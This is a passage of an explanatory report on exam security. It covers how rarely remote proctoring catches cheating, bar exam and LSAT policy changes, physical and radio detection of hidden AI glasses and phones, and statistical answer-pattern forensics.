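To measure how often remote proctoring catches cheating, Bergmans and colleagues gave a specially written test to 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They asked six students to cheat using methods they chose themselves and five others to act nervous without cheating. The remaining 19 took the test normally.

The software, Proctorio, flagged none of the 30 students, six of whom were cheating. Human reviewers, who didn't know which students were cheating, caught one of the six and wrongly suspected one of the 24 honest students, a false positive rate of 4%.

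The researchers then adjusted the software's settings specifically to expose the students they knew had cheated. Three of the six remained undetectable whatever the settings, so the recordings probably did not contain the evidence needed to catch them.

Six cheats are too few to estimate the software's detection rate precisely. Software that caught 40% of cheats would miss all six about 5% of the time (0.6⁶), so a rate above 40% looks unlikely against people like these students, who had more technical skill than most candidates and risked nothing by cheating. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024) cites the experiment and notes that there is little peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating.

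Caveon, an exam security company, sends undercover testers into real certification and licensing exams at the request of the organizations that run them. Its *Testing Proctors Miss More Than 90% of Cheating Attempts* (2026) covers more than 100 sittings in the United States, some at home and some in test centers. In both settings, testers completed over 90% of their scripted violations undetected. When proctors did notice a violation, they usually gave a warning and let the exam continue.

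| Test | Who was watching | Who tried to cheat | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergmans and colleagues | Software | 6 students | None |
| Bergmans and colleagues | Human reviewers using the software's highlights | 6 students | 1 |
| Caveon, at home | Remote proctors | Testers photographing questions | 4% |
| Caveon, in test centers | Proctors in the room | Testers photographing questions | 18%, all after taking the photographs |
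| NCBE pilot | Software and a live proctor | 1 staff member | 1 |

Caveon sells an alternative to ordinary proctoring, so it benefits from alarming results. It also did not say how many sittings took place in each setting. If half were remote, the 4% would be about one person and the 18% about four, too few to show that proctors in a room notice phones more often. The settings differed more clearly in access to phones. Every tester at home had one nearby, but only 52% of those in test centers got one into the exam room.

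NCBE's result is weak evidence of the system's sensitivity because the staff member was the only person known to be breaking the rules. A system that detected half of all violations would have had an even chance of passing the test.

### What the detection figures mean

Baek mentions a jump of about eight percentage points in the cheating that ProctorU, a remote proctoring company, detected in spring 2020. The Hechinger Report's *Another problem with shifting education online* gives the underlying numbers. ProctorU caught people cheating in under 1% of 340,000 exams from January to March, and in more than 8% of 1.3 million exams from April to June, when universities had moved online.

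ProctorU's later figures are lower. eCampus News' *Proctored exams show increased cheating rates* (2022) gives confirmed violation rates of 0.48% for the 15 months before the pandemic, 3.9% for 2020 and 6.6% for 2021. The figures for 2020 are hard to reconcile. A rate of 8% from April to June means at least 104,000 cases in three months. If ProctorU supervised about three million exams in 2020, as its figures imply it did in 2021, a rate of 3.9% would mean only 117,000 cases for the whole year. The company may have changed what it counted as cheating.

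ProctorU's figures include only the cheating it noticed, mostly in university courses, and the schools made the final decisions. They show that remote proctors can catch careless cheaters. In one case, reviewers found that one man had taken tests for at least a dozen students at seven universities. A spreadsheet of their names and login details was pinned to the wall behind him, in view of the camera.

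Supervision might also deter cheating that it would fail to detect. Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, studied two university courses that began recording students by webcam during exams but otherwise stayed the same. Scores fell afterward, which suggests that some students had been cheating and stopped. Most students in the Twente experiment also believed that proctoring would deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare proctoring to a placebo. The effect depends on students not knowing how little the software catches, which they can learn from the experiment's results.

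### Similar scores at home and in the room

Several comparisons of exams taken at home and in supervised rooms found no sign that people did better at home, which is the best argument for remote proctoring. *Effect of Remote Proctoring of the Orthopaedic In-training Examination on Scores* compares 2,571 American trainee surgeons who sat a 267-question test remotely with 1,834 who sat it in person. The remote group averaged 162.2 correct answers and the in-person group 163.0, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

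*Remote versus on-site proctored exam* reports the same for 472 remote and 121 on-site applicants to a training program for family doctors. NBME, which writes exams for American medical students, found that remote scores were slightly higher in some subjects and slightly lower in others. *Changes in Academic Performance after Transitioning to Remote Proctoring* reports that at a pharmacy school, one year group's scores fell after the switch and the other's rose. *Comparability and Integrity of Online Remote vs. Onsite Proctored Credentialing Exams* (2022) found low rates of suspicious behavior in professional exams, with no significant difference between homes and test centers.

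These studies suggest that cheating was not widespread in the exams they covered, but a few people could have cheated without noticeably changing the averages. If 2% of the remote surgeons had each gained 20 correct answers, the remote average would have risen by only 0.4 correct answers, well within the study's margin of error. The trainees also had less reason to cheat than a law graduate facing the bar exam. The data come from the early years of remote testing, when a hidden phone could search for information but could not reliably answer a difficult question.

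### Who the software flags

The Twente experiment produced few false accusations, but other systems have produced many. In October 2020, nearly 9,000 people took California's bar exam online, and ExamSoft's software flagged 3,190 of them, according to the digital rights group EFF. Bloomberg Tax's *Third of California Online Bar Exams Cited for Possible Cheating* reports that the state bar sent many candidates formal notices of possible violations. Officials in the biggest states later cleared thousands of candidates, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Cheating Scandal Aside, New Remote Bar Looks a Lot Like Old One* (2021).

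Even if 5% of the California candidates had cheated and the software had flagged all of them, it would also have flagged 32% of the honest candidates, about 2,700 people. Investigators would have had about six innocent suspects for each guilty one.

Proctoring software also flags some groups of students more than others. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined results from another system, Respondus Monitor, for 357 students in four courses at the University of Louisville in fall 2020. Students with the darkest skin received an average of 6.07 flags per exam, against 1.19 for those with the lightest, mainly because the software often failed to detect darker faces and reported the students as missing.

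The researchers then watched 298 of the recordings and found possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. The software had rated eight of those 12 as low priority for review. An instructor who watched only the higher-priority recordings would have missed most of the possible cheating and spent more time than necessary on dark-skinned students. The study covers one version of one product, so newer software may do better, and only 41 students were in the darkest-skinned group.

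Bar candidates had the same problem. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes a law graduate whose software could not identify his face during a practice exam. He tried more lights, then tried his bathroom, the brightest room in his apartment.

The evidence on disabled candidates is mostly individual accounts. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 American students who had official exam accommodations. The students feared that the proctoring system would mistake their behavior for cheating, and some said this worry distracted them from the exam. The paper also cites earlier reports of software flagging repetitive movements, and of a student ejected from a test for using a zoom function. Sixteen interviews cannot show how often this happens,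 but a system that looks for unusual movement will predictably flag people whose disabilities make them move differently.

*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that remote proctors were less likely to report violations by people whose nationality was similar to their own. Decisions that drew on AI signals may have been less prone to this bias, though the researchers want more evidence.

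### The bar exam goes home and comes back

Bar examiners adopted remote exams during the pandemic because exam halls were unsafe and law graduates with large debts could not work as lawyers until they passed. Roughly 30,000 people took the first remote bar exam in October 2020, according to GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?*. In July 2021, 30 jurisdictions still held remote exams and 25 held them in person, by NCBE's count.

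By the winter of 2022–2023, Baek was arguing that in-person proctors offered the best chance of deterring and detecting cheating. Reused questions can also be stolen. Dean Barbieri, who used to run California's bar exam, told ABA Journal that one person could force examiners to discard all 200 multiple-choice questions. A candidate at home could photograph the questions with an ordinary phone, even without using AI to answer them.

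California's state bar replaced NCBE's questions with its own exam to save an expected $3.8 million. Candidates could take the new exam remotely or at test centers from February 2025, but the software disconnected some of them and left others unsure whether it had saved their answers. The state bar lowered the pass mark for the nearly 3,900 people who finished, and gave provisional licenses to some who failed. The state's supreme court ordered an in-person exam for July.

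The California State Auditor put the cost at $5.1 million or more, excluding lawsuits, plus at least $4 million in revenue lost to refunds and fee waivers. The state bar sued the company that delivered and proctored the exam. A contractor had also drafted 29 of the questions with ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *AI technological cashouts and exam reform*.

The main problem with California's exam was unreliable software, which also affected candidates at test centers, although the failure is often treated as proof that remote exams are insecure. It shows how expensive a rushed change can be, but it provides almost no evidence of how many people cheated. It also made the state cautious. In January 2026 its bar leaders put off choosing the form of the July 2028 exam, according to Bloomberg Law's *Decision Paralysis on the State Bar Exam* (2026).

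NCBE has moved its bar exam onto computers but kept candidates in supervised rooms. Its NextGen exam, which some jurisdictions began using in July 2026, runs on candidates' own laptops at approved sites. According to ABA Journal, the plan is for candidates to log in to the site's secure Wi-Fi with a password for their room, after which encrypted questions stream to their laptops. Using candidates' laptops avoids supplying machines for an exam that as many as 50,176 people have taken at once.

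Kara Smith, NCBE's chief product officer, said in ABA Journal's *Could the bar exam become on demand?* that many candidates want a remote exam but "the technology is just not there yet". Before offering one, she said, NCBE would need to prevent impersonation, theft of questions and outside help. She also wanted reliable equipment, private rooms, fair treatment of disabled and poorer candidates, and the confidence of courts and the public.

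NCBE needs volunteers to try out new questions, and remote sessions like those in its August 2026 pilot would let it recruit people from more places more often. Dubbert writes that NCBE is not exploring remote delivery of the real exam. For the pilot, NCBE limited the possible damage by using questions that will never appear in a real exam.

### Why the LSAT and ACCA changed course

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT, had let candidates choose between testing at home and at a test center since August 2023. In January 2026, about 60% went to a center, according to WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026). The home option ended for most people with the August 2026 test.

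LSAC's stated reasons for returning the LSAT to in-person testing were security and fewer technical problems. In *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, LSAC's chief of staff, Krinsky, reports that remote candidates made up about 40% of the total but received the majority of score holds, which delay a result while LSAC checks it. That makes a remote candidate at least 1.5 times as likely as an in-person candidate to have a score held. A hold isn't proof of cheating, and LSAC did not say how many ended in a penalty. Some of the difference may also come from cheats choosing to test at home, but that would still support the change, because in-person testing takes away their easier option.

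Krinsky explains in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China* that LSAC had already stopped online testing there after October 2025 because companies in the country were selling cheating services. Neither announcement mentions AI. The threat LSAC describes is organized cheating, which supervised rooms should make considerably harder, although Krinsky concedes that they are "not a panacea".

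ACCA, which has over 250,000 members worldwide, changed its rules at about the same time. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* says that it stopped selling remote versions of its on-demand exams on November 4, 2025, and moved its scheduled exams into centers from March 2026. Students can still test remotely in countries without a center. ACCA closes one loophole by canceling the result if a student books in one country and takes the exam in another, but students who test remotely under the exception still earn the same qualification with weaker supervision.

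ACCA's page refers only to concerns about security "as technology evolves", but its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that cheating methods had become too sophisticated for the available safeguards, according to Starling Insights' *ACCA Ends Remote Exams Amid Cheating Concerns* (2026). Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* describes a sharp rise in misconduct, but ACCA's page gives no number of cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise involved AI.

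### What candidates lose

Home exams spare candidates the cost of travel and a hotel, and some people cannot easily reach a test center. An adviser quoted in The Daily Texan's *National law school admissions test removes remote option* (2026) worried about this expense. According to Krinsky, in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*, LSAC allows remote testing under live human supervision for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours' travel from a center, and for some with medical needs.

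LSAC also promised more places at test centers than the total number of people who tested in the same month a year earlier. Registrations for August 2026 were about 5% higher than for the previous August, according to LSAC's *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon*, so the change did not cause an obvious fall in demand. Registrations could still have fallen among rural or poorer candidates.

Some programs have kept home exams. ACCA still offers its sustainability diploma remotely in every country, and the testing company ETS advertises remote proctoring for licensing exams alongside its test centers. Remote testing is easier to defend for a modest certificate than for a license to represent clients in court. A body that keeps it for a licensing exam should at least use undercover testers and publish the results, because an absence of complaints or odd scores is no evidence that the proctoring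 works.

### Has anyone used AI to cheat in a bar exam?

No confirmed case of cheating with AI on a bar exam has become public. The closest is the October 2026 arrest at the bar exam in São Luís, where police allege that AI was used. A Reddit user claimed in 2022 to have cheated on the Illinois bar exam, but Baek acknowledges that the claim may have been a hoax, and the post she describes does not involve AI.

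Confirmed cheating in lawyers' exams has involved methods older than AI. A tribunal in Ontario, Canada, denied one candidate a license because his answers in a November 2021 exam closely matched a leaked answer key, according to Law Times' *LSO tribunal's 2025 annual report highlights decisions made on licensing exam cheating*. Someone who used only an AI model and aimed for a modest pass would leave no such match, so the lack of confirmed AI cases is weak evidence that nobody has cheated this way.

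Other professional exams do have confirmed cases, and South Korea's are the clearest. OECD's *AI-Enabled Smart Glasses Used for Cheating in Financial Analyst Exam* (2026) reports that the Korea Financial Investment Association banned a candidate from all its exams for five years for using AI smart glasses in a financial analyst exam. Moving exams out of candidates' homes would not have stopped Han, the tax accountant candidate, because he was already in a supervised hall.

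## Can hidden devices be found in the exam room?

Staff can search candidates for devices in a supervised exam room, but no technique finds all of them. Phones are the easiest to find because they contain a lot of metal and send out strong radio signals. AI glasses are harder to find, and in most known cases a proctor found them by noticing something odd. Exam authorities publish almost nothing about how many devices their checks miss, so the number of people they catch is only a minimum for the number who bring devices in.

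### What a device gives away

| Technique | What it picks up | What it misses | What causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal detector | Metal parts | Devices with very little metal | Belts, dental braces, implants |
| Inspection by hand | Odd shape, weight, lenses or warmth | Devices that look ordinary, or that staff never see | Thick frames, hearing aids |
| Signal monitoring | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and mobile transmissions | Devices that are off or do not transmit | Phones and routers nearby, some medical devices |
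| Thermal camera | Heat from a working chip or battery | Devices that are off or use little power | Body heat, objects a candidate has just held |
| Stray-emission detector | Faint radio noise from a working circuit | Devices that are off or too far away | Other electronics in the room |
| Built-in light or sound | A warning that the maker designed in | Devices made without one | Permitted devices that beep or light up |

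Switching off networks and jamming are missing from the table because they try to make a device useless without finding it.

### Metal detectors and inspection

A metal detector produces a changing magnetic field, which creates small electric currents in any metal nearby. Those currents produce their own magnetic field, which sets off the detector. A phone gives a strong response, but a tiny earpiece gives a weak one, so a detector sensitive enough to find an earpiece will also react to buttons and zips.

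A metal detector cannot identify the object it detects. Taiwan used metal detection for the first time in its 2026 Advanced Subjects Test, which many students take to get into university. According to Taiwan News, a proctor noticed a student who seemed to be wearing smart glasses in the physics exam. The student denied it, and a metal detector reportedly confirmed that they were AI glasses. The detector probably showed only that the frame contained more metal than an ordinary pair, and staff concluded that they were AI glasses. Its main use here was to settle the proctor's suspicion.

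Inspecting glasses by hand works better when staff know what to look for. In South Korea, the organizer of the TOEIC, an English test that many employers use, trains supervisors to recognize AI glasses. Its proctors caught two candidates using them in May 2026 (The Korea Times, *TOEIC takers caught using AI smart glasses during exams in Korea*, 2026). But Lin Che, a product manager in the smart-glasses industry, expects the devices to become harder to detect as they shrink and look more like ordinary glasses (Zou, *More universities ban smart devices in exam halls*, 2026).

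A single inspection also covers only the glasses that a candidate is wearing at that moment. The Taiwanese candidate whose smart glasses were giving off heat had passed an earlier check at National Taiwan University in May 2026. Staff had noticed the candidate wearing a hood in hot weather but found nothing wrong. They became suspicious again during the exam and discovered that the candidate had changed glasses, according to SBS Star's *Why a Hoodie in This Weather?* (2026). Staff therefore need to inspect candidates at the door and again later, at a time that candidates cannot predict.

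An exam authority could supply all glasses itself so that inspectors don't have to tell ordinary glasses from smart ones. *PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (2026) proposes question papers that people can read only through glasses that staff hand out and collect. Candidates who need vision correction would get prescription inserts. This would remove most of the judgment from inspection, but staff would have to fit lenses for a large share of the candidates, and anyone with a wrong or missing insert could not read the paper. It would also not prevent candidates from wearing a camera elsewhere.

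### Listening for radio signals

A phone transmits when it contacts a mobile mast or sends data, and Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices transmit over shorter distances. A radio detector picks up these transmissions without reading their contents, but it can't easily locate their source. A signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a device two meters away is 25 times stronger than the signal from an identical one ten meters away. But phones vary their power by much more than that, so a strong signal from the corridor can look like a weak one from the next desk. Staff have to walk around and see where the reading rises.

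Spain has used radio detectors more openly than most countries. Its regions organize their own versions of the PAU, the university entrance exam also known as Selectividad, and press reports name eight of the 17 regions as using detectors by June 2026. Galicia started in 2019, after catching students with hidden earpieces, according to El Cronista. Its staff visit classrooms at random, and if a detector picks up a signal, they identify the student and write an official report. Murcia extended the checks in 2026 to all 12 of its exam sites and about 8,000 candidates. The Balearic Islands introduced detectors alongside penalties that range from a reprimand to losing every result, according to Ara Balears' *Selectividad 2026 introduces anti-'cheating' detectors and toughens penalties for exam fraud* (2026).

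Catalonia used phone detectors for its 45,821 candidates in what its universities minister called a pilot. Ara's *Mobile phone detectors will not be in all PAU classrooms* (2026) reports that every university had detectors, but not all 1,500 classrooms did. Organizers distributed them at random, and proctors could ask for one if they were suspicious. Candidates left their belongings at the side of the room, which made it easier to tell a phone in a bag from one in a pocket. Clocks were projected on the wall, so candidates didn't need watches.

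The regions chose radio detectors mainly because of nanopinganillos, earpieces small enough to sit inside the ear canal. An earpiece that only receives sends out no signal, so the detector is more likely to find the phone that supplies the answers. Finding the phone is enough to expose the candidate if it is in the room.

Detectors have produced few published results. Catalan officials said that no one had ever been caught by a detector in the PAU, though detectors had exposed people in other large exams, including the one that allocates doctors' specialist training places. Galicia's earlier cases suggest that the officials meant Catalonia's PAU, not all of Spain's. In Cantabria, more than 3,000 candidates had taken the first paper with "no notable incidences" and "some case under study", according to Ground News' *Machado and Laforet Premiere the PAU 2026 in Cantabria*. These reports don't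 give the number of alarms, so we can't tell from them how often detectors led staff to innocent students.

The detectors may also deter cheating. The University of La Laguna, in the Canary Islands, approved them for its own exams partly for that reason, according to Libertad Digital's *La Universidad de La Laguna usará detectores de radiofrecuencia en exámenes* (2026). If checks are random, a few detectors can worry candidates in every room. But as with webcam proctoring, the effect will fade if candidates learn that the equipment rarely finds anything.

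### Cutting the connection

Before the 2026 CSAT, South Korean officials considered switching off public Wi-Fi at exam sites, Stan reports. This is cheap and legal, but it doesn't stop phones with their own mobile connection. Algeria, Iraq and Syria have gone further and cut off internet access across large parts of the country during school exams, which also disrupts businesses, hospitals and other users.

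A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that phones use, so the phone can't pick out the signal from its mast. The noise can pass through the walls of an exam hall, so a jammer can also block an emergency call from the street. Many countries forbid jammers for this reason, including South Korea and the United States, where federal law makes no exception for classrooms. In Britain, deliberate interference with radio is an offense, although Parliament made an exception for prisons in 2012. China jams signals at the gaokao, and India lets official exam bodies use low-power jammers with government permission.

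Jamming also makes signal monitoring harder, because a detector cannot easily pick up a phone's signal through the noise. An authority that uses both has to separate them by time or frequency. Where jamming is legal, it probably protects the exam better because it stops connections that no one has noticed, though monitoring is better for identifying cheats.

A model that runs on the candidate's own equipment keeps working despite jamming or a shutdown, and that equipment need not be a phone or glasses. *VueBuds* (2026) describes wireless earbuds with cameras that never send images to a remote server. The wearer has to say a wake word to activate the camera, so this version would be nearly useless in a silent hall.

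### Heat and stray emissions

A working chip gives off heat, so a thermal camera a few desks away might have shown that the glasses at National Taiwan University were hot. But the contrast between a warm frame and the warm skin beside it is small. Thermal images can also reveal a good deal about a person's body, which helps explain why South Korean officials doubted that they would use thermal cameras on half a million teenagers.

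Engineers have developed other ways to find hidden cameras, mostly for hotel rooms and rented homes. Some detect light reflected by the lens, and others detect heat or electromagnetic emissions. According to *CamLoPA* (2024), these methods require the detector to be close to the camera. Looking for reflections would be especially difficult in an exam hall, because many candidates wear glasses, which also reflect light.

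The most promising approach uses radio noise that devices emit by accident. Every digital device contains a clock signal that keeps its processor and memory in step, and the wiring leaks a little of it. A camera leaks this signal whenever it is on, even if it sends no data. *SpyDir* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a portable antenna array that estimates the direction of the leak. The array worked at distances of up to 3.6 meters and located hidden cameras to within about 20 centimeters on average, while two established methods were off by more than two meters.

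An error of 20 centimeters is small enough to single out one desk. But at 3.6 meters the direction could be off by nearly 20 degrees, or about 1.3 meters to the side, which could point to a neighbor. A detector with that range covers about 40 square meters, roughly half a large classroom, so staff would have to use it from several positions. The tests measured how accurately the equipment locates a camera, not how often it misses one or reacts to a harmless device. Candidates' calculators, digital watches and hearing aids also leak clock signals.

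Some kinds of device can be detected from farther away. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a survey of ways to identify devices, describes a system that finds hidden receivers from up to 30 meters away by transmitting bait messages and picking up the faint emissions from a receiver's memory as it stores them. Another detects one type of simple radio receiver from 26 meters away. An exam authority would need a system that worked on many kinds of device at once, in a room full of people.

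### Lights and beeps

Makers could help by designing glasses that are easier to notice. Several, including Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, already have a light that comes on during recording, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026). Stan reports that South Korean officials are discussing whether to require AI devices to flash or beep while in use. Lin has suggested more visible camera indicators.

It is unclear how well the existing lights work. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, describes a study of recording practices that relied on wearers' experiences, so the study did not measure how often bystanders notice the lights. A proctor watching 30 candidates from the front of a room would probably notice a small light less reliably than someone talking to the wearer. A beep would be much more useful because proctors wouldn't need to be looking at the candidate.

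A national rule would mainly affect products sold legally in that country. In the TOEIC cases, one pair was a model sold by overseas online stores, and the other was a model not yet released in South Korea. Unbranded miniature cameras would be even harder to regulate. A beep requirement would therefore catch careless users of popular brands, but it would need international agreement to do much more.

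### How known cheats came to light

The cases below include only those in which the first clue is known.

| Case | First clue | Type |
|---|---|---|
| National Taiwan University entrance exam, May 2026 | The candidate stared oddly at the paper and kept bringing it closer | Odd behavior |
| South China Agricultural University exam, Guangzhou, July 2026 | A green light flashed in the lens | Chance |
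| TOEIC, South Korea, two cases in May 2026 | Proctors became suspicious of the glasses | Inspection |
| Advanced Subjects Test, Taiwan, 2026 | A proctor noticed the glasses | Inspection |
| General Scholastic Ability Test, Taiwan, January 2026 | A hidden translation device spoke aloud | Chance |
| Waseda University entrance exam, Japan, 2024 | Someone who had received the questions told the university | Tip-off |
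| TOEIC, Japan, 2025 | The organizer alerted police to suspicious candidates | Tip-off |
| Tax accountant exam, South Korea, 2026 | Other candidates did not believe the top scorer's marks | Scores |

Sources disagree about details of two cases. Yang and Chin's *First case of AI glass cheating caught in NTU entrance exams* describes the National Taiwan University candidate as a medical school applicant, while SBS Star reports that the exam was for dentistry. Financial News (2026) reports that proctors found the South Korean TOEIC glasses before the test began, but The Star's *South Korea reports first exam cheating cases using AI smart glasses* (2026) quotes the organizer as saying that proctors reported them shortly after it started. The timing matters because a candidate caught after the start may already have photographed questions.

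In Guangzhou, invigilators saw the light about ten minutes into the exam and told the student to take off the glasses, according to Dunya News' *AI smart glasses cheating attempt foiled during university exam in China* (2026). The student then admitted using them. Zou reports that the university also has software that watches its exam halls for suspicious behavior, such as head-turning and hands under the desk, but the invigilators noticed the light, not the software. Afterward, inspectors reportedly checked black-framed glasses more closely, according to Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026). That is reasonable after one case, but it would train staff to look for equipment that has already been used to cheat.

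*Translation devices, mascots cost students in university entrance exam* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese translation device read several English sentences aloud during the English exam. Such an obvious failure reveals very little about whether devices that work properly can be found.

The cheating in the Japanese cases depended on help from other people. At Waseda, the candidate photographed questions with camera glasses and asked people online for answers, and one of them became suspicious and alerted the university. In the TOEIC case, police arrested a man at a test center in Tokyo on suspicion of sitting the exam under a false name and relaying answers to others. The organizer later canceled the results of 803 people. If the Waseda candidate had sent the pictures to an AI model instead, there would have been no helper to alert the university.

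None of the cases in the table began with a metal detector, a radio survey or a thermal camera, partly because a phone caught by a detector at the door is less likely to reach the news. Technical methods do find phones, as South Korea's emergency alerts did. For AI glasses, though, the evidence so far favors a proctor who knows what the glasses look like and walks around the room.

### How many cases go unseen

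Every proctor-detected case in the table involved a device that was hot, lit, noisy or noticeably odd, or a candidate who behaved strangely. Candidates whose equipment worked and who stayed calm would not appear in it. Thomas Corbin, the Deakin University researcher, said in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) that "most of the cases that we are seeing are just happenstance." He favors replacing exams with other kinds of assessment, so he has a reason to stress the weaknesses of exams, but the table supports him on this.

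Ofqual's *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), from England's exams regulator, counts 5,025 cases of student malpractice in the summer 2025 school exams, up from 4,090 in 2022. Phones or other communication devices were involved in 2,225 of the 2025 cases, or about one case for every 620 students. South Korea found smart devices at roughly one-eighth of that rate in the 2026 CSAT, despite searching much harder. English students sit many papers over several weeks, which gives them more chances to forget they are carrying a phone, and the CSAT's heavy publicity probably led many students to leave their phones at home.

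The English count understates cheating because it includes a case only if someone notices the device, the school reports it, and the exam board imposes a penalty. Ofqual's *Background information for malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) explains that the figures leave out cases without a penalty and those still under investigation. Schools have to report every incident, but they also have an interest in their own students' results.

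The count also overstates cheating because the device category includes students who carried a phone but never used it. About 20% of the cases involving only phones or similar devices ended with a warning, 55% with lost marks and 24% with disqualification. The published categories don't separate smart glasses from phones or show whether anyone consulted an AI model. The 100 AI cases that Ofqual reports are for plagiarism, not for getting live help in an exam hall.

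If a check raises no false accusations, dividing the number of cheats caught by the check's sensitivity (the share of cheats it catches) gives the total number of cheats. Supervisors caught five people using devices at the 2026 CSAT. In Caveon's undercover tests, proctors in test centers caught 18% of the testers who photographed questions. At that rate, there would have been about 28 device users at the CSAT (5 ÷ 0.18), and at a sensitivity of 5% there would have been 100. Neither figure is a serious estimate, because Caveon's sample was small and the CSAT supervisors were on high alert. The total depends strongly on sensitivity, which nobody has measured at the CSAT.

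An authority could better estimate how many devices are hidden by having two teams check the same candidates separately, before anyone removes a device. Suppose that inspectors find 20 devices, a radio survey finds 15, and 10 devices appear in both results. The inspectors found two-thirds of the devices in the radio survey, which suggests that their 20 are two-thirds of all the devices, for a total of 30. This assumes that a device missed by one team is no harder for the other to find. Carefully hidden devices are probably harder for both, so the true total would be higher than 30.

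### An alarm that staff can check

Unlike most other ways of detecting cheating, a physical search lets staff quickly find out whether an alarm was right. If a detector sounds and the candidate has a phone, the phone is the evidence. If a belt buckle set it off, the candidate can go on to sit the exam. An authority can therefore use a sensitive detector even if it produces many false alarms. At the CSAT, a 2% false alarm rate would mean about 11,000 of them, or about eight per test center. At three minutes each, checking them would take one person about 25 minutes at each center.

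Mexico's national university, UNAM, had a much worse experience with alarms that it could not check by having candidates empty their pockets, such as software accusing someone of looking away from the screen. It used AI to monitor an online entrance exam in 2026, wrongly accused thousands of candidates and had to make 40,000 people repeat the test, according to Qué!'s *La UNAM cazó a tramposos con IA y acabó acusando a inocentes* (2026).

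Finding a device proves that a candidate had it, but a search can miss a device and can't establish whether one helped. *SEOYUN* (2026) points out that bans, observation and radio surveys address only whether forbidden equipment is present, not whether a photographed page produced a useful answer. Rules that punish possession avoid this question. Searches have to happen before candidates leave the building, because afterwards an authority has only the answers, the scores and whatever records the phone and AI companies kept.

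## Can answers and scores show that AI was used?

After an exam, the authority can calculate how likely an honest candidate would be to give a particular set of answers. This kind of score forensics works best against older cheating rings that share an answer key, because any mistakes in the key appear on every paper. A strong AI model may make hardly any mistakes, so its answers leave much less evidence. In a national exam, most of the people a statistical check flags are also likely to be honest.

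### Right on hard questions, wrong on easy ones

Person-fit statistics measure how well a candidate's pattern of right and wrong answers fits their ability. Someone of average ability should get most of the easy questions right and most of the hard ones wrong. If the reverse happens, the candidate may have had help, made lucky guesses or studied an odd selection of topics.

One of the most popular of these statistics is called l_z. It uses the probability P that a candidate of a given ability answers a question correctly, which comes from the kind of model that Inep uses to score the Enem. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

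l_z = Σ (X − P) ln(P / (1 − P)) / √(Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²)

X is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sums run over all the questions. Missing an easy question or getting a hard one right lowers l_z.

Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance of getting each of ten easy questions right and a 20% chance on each of ten hard ones. If she gets eight easy and two hard questions right, her l_z is 0. If she gets four easy and six hard questions right, her total is still ten but her l_z is −4.5. Only about one honest candidate in 100 should fall below −2.3. In practice fewer do, because the authority has to estimate ability from the same answers. Sinharay derives a correction for this that works on long tests.

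Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tested four related statistics that measure how unusual a pattern of answers is compared with the other papers. They used a school chemistry test and 20 questions from a real university entrance exam. They had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each answer both tests 20 times, and mixed the results with students' papers. The chatbots' patterns were clearly more unusual than the students' on both tests. Most of the difference vanished when chatbots produced 25% of the papers, because their patterns were then less unusual. That weakness matters little in a national exam where few candidates cheat. A bigger limitation is that the study compared groups, which does not show how many honest candidates a cutoff would flag.

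In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, Sorenson and Hanson (2024) set their cutoff low enough to catch every ChatGPT attempt, and on most of their 20 exams it flagged fewer than 10% of the students. Florida State University, which was behind the research, advertised this as "almost 100-percent accuracy". But a false positive rate of even 5% would flag about 27,500 honest candidates at the CSAT.

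Both studies used models that were much weaker than today's. According to FSU, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard one right. A current model that gets nearly everything right makes too few mistakes to show this pattern. Han, who got 159 of 160 questions right in South Korea's tax accountant exam, would have been hard to catch with a person-fit check.

The method has a better chance against a weak candidate whose hidden device keeps failing, because the candidate would get help on some hard questions but not on some easy ones. Strugatski and Alexandron warn that learning disabilities can also produce odd answer patterns, so even a very low l_z may have an innocent explanation.

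### Two papers with the same mistakes

Answer-similarity indices compare two candidates' papers. Matching right answers are weak evidence of copying, because good students agree on them anyway, so some indices count only matching wrong answers. If two candidates both got N questions wrong, the probability that they chose the same wrong option on at least k of them by chance is

Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to N

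Here p is the chance that two people working independently pick the same wrong option, and C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j questions out of N. *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, a guide to this method, uses the example of two people who chose the same wrong option on 18 of the 20 questions they both got wrong. If candidates chose at random among four wrong options, p would be 25% and the probability of at least 18 matches would be about 1.6 in a billion. Real candidates tend to pick the same tempting option, so p is often higher.

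ETS, which has long run the SAT admissions test, used a related measure, the K-index. Holland (1996), in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*, found that it tends to overestimate the probability of an innocent match, which makes it less likely to flag honest candidates.

Other indices also use the right answers. They calculate how many matches to expect from two people of the candidates' abilities, and then how far the real number exceeds it:

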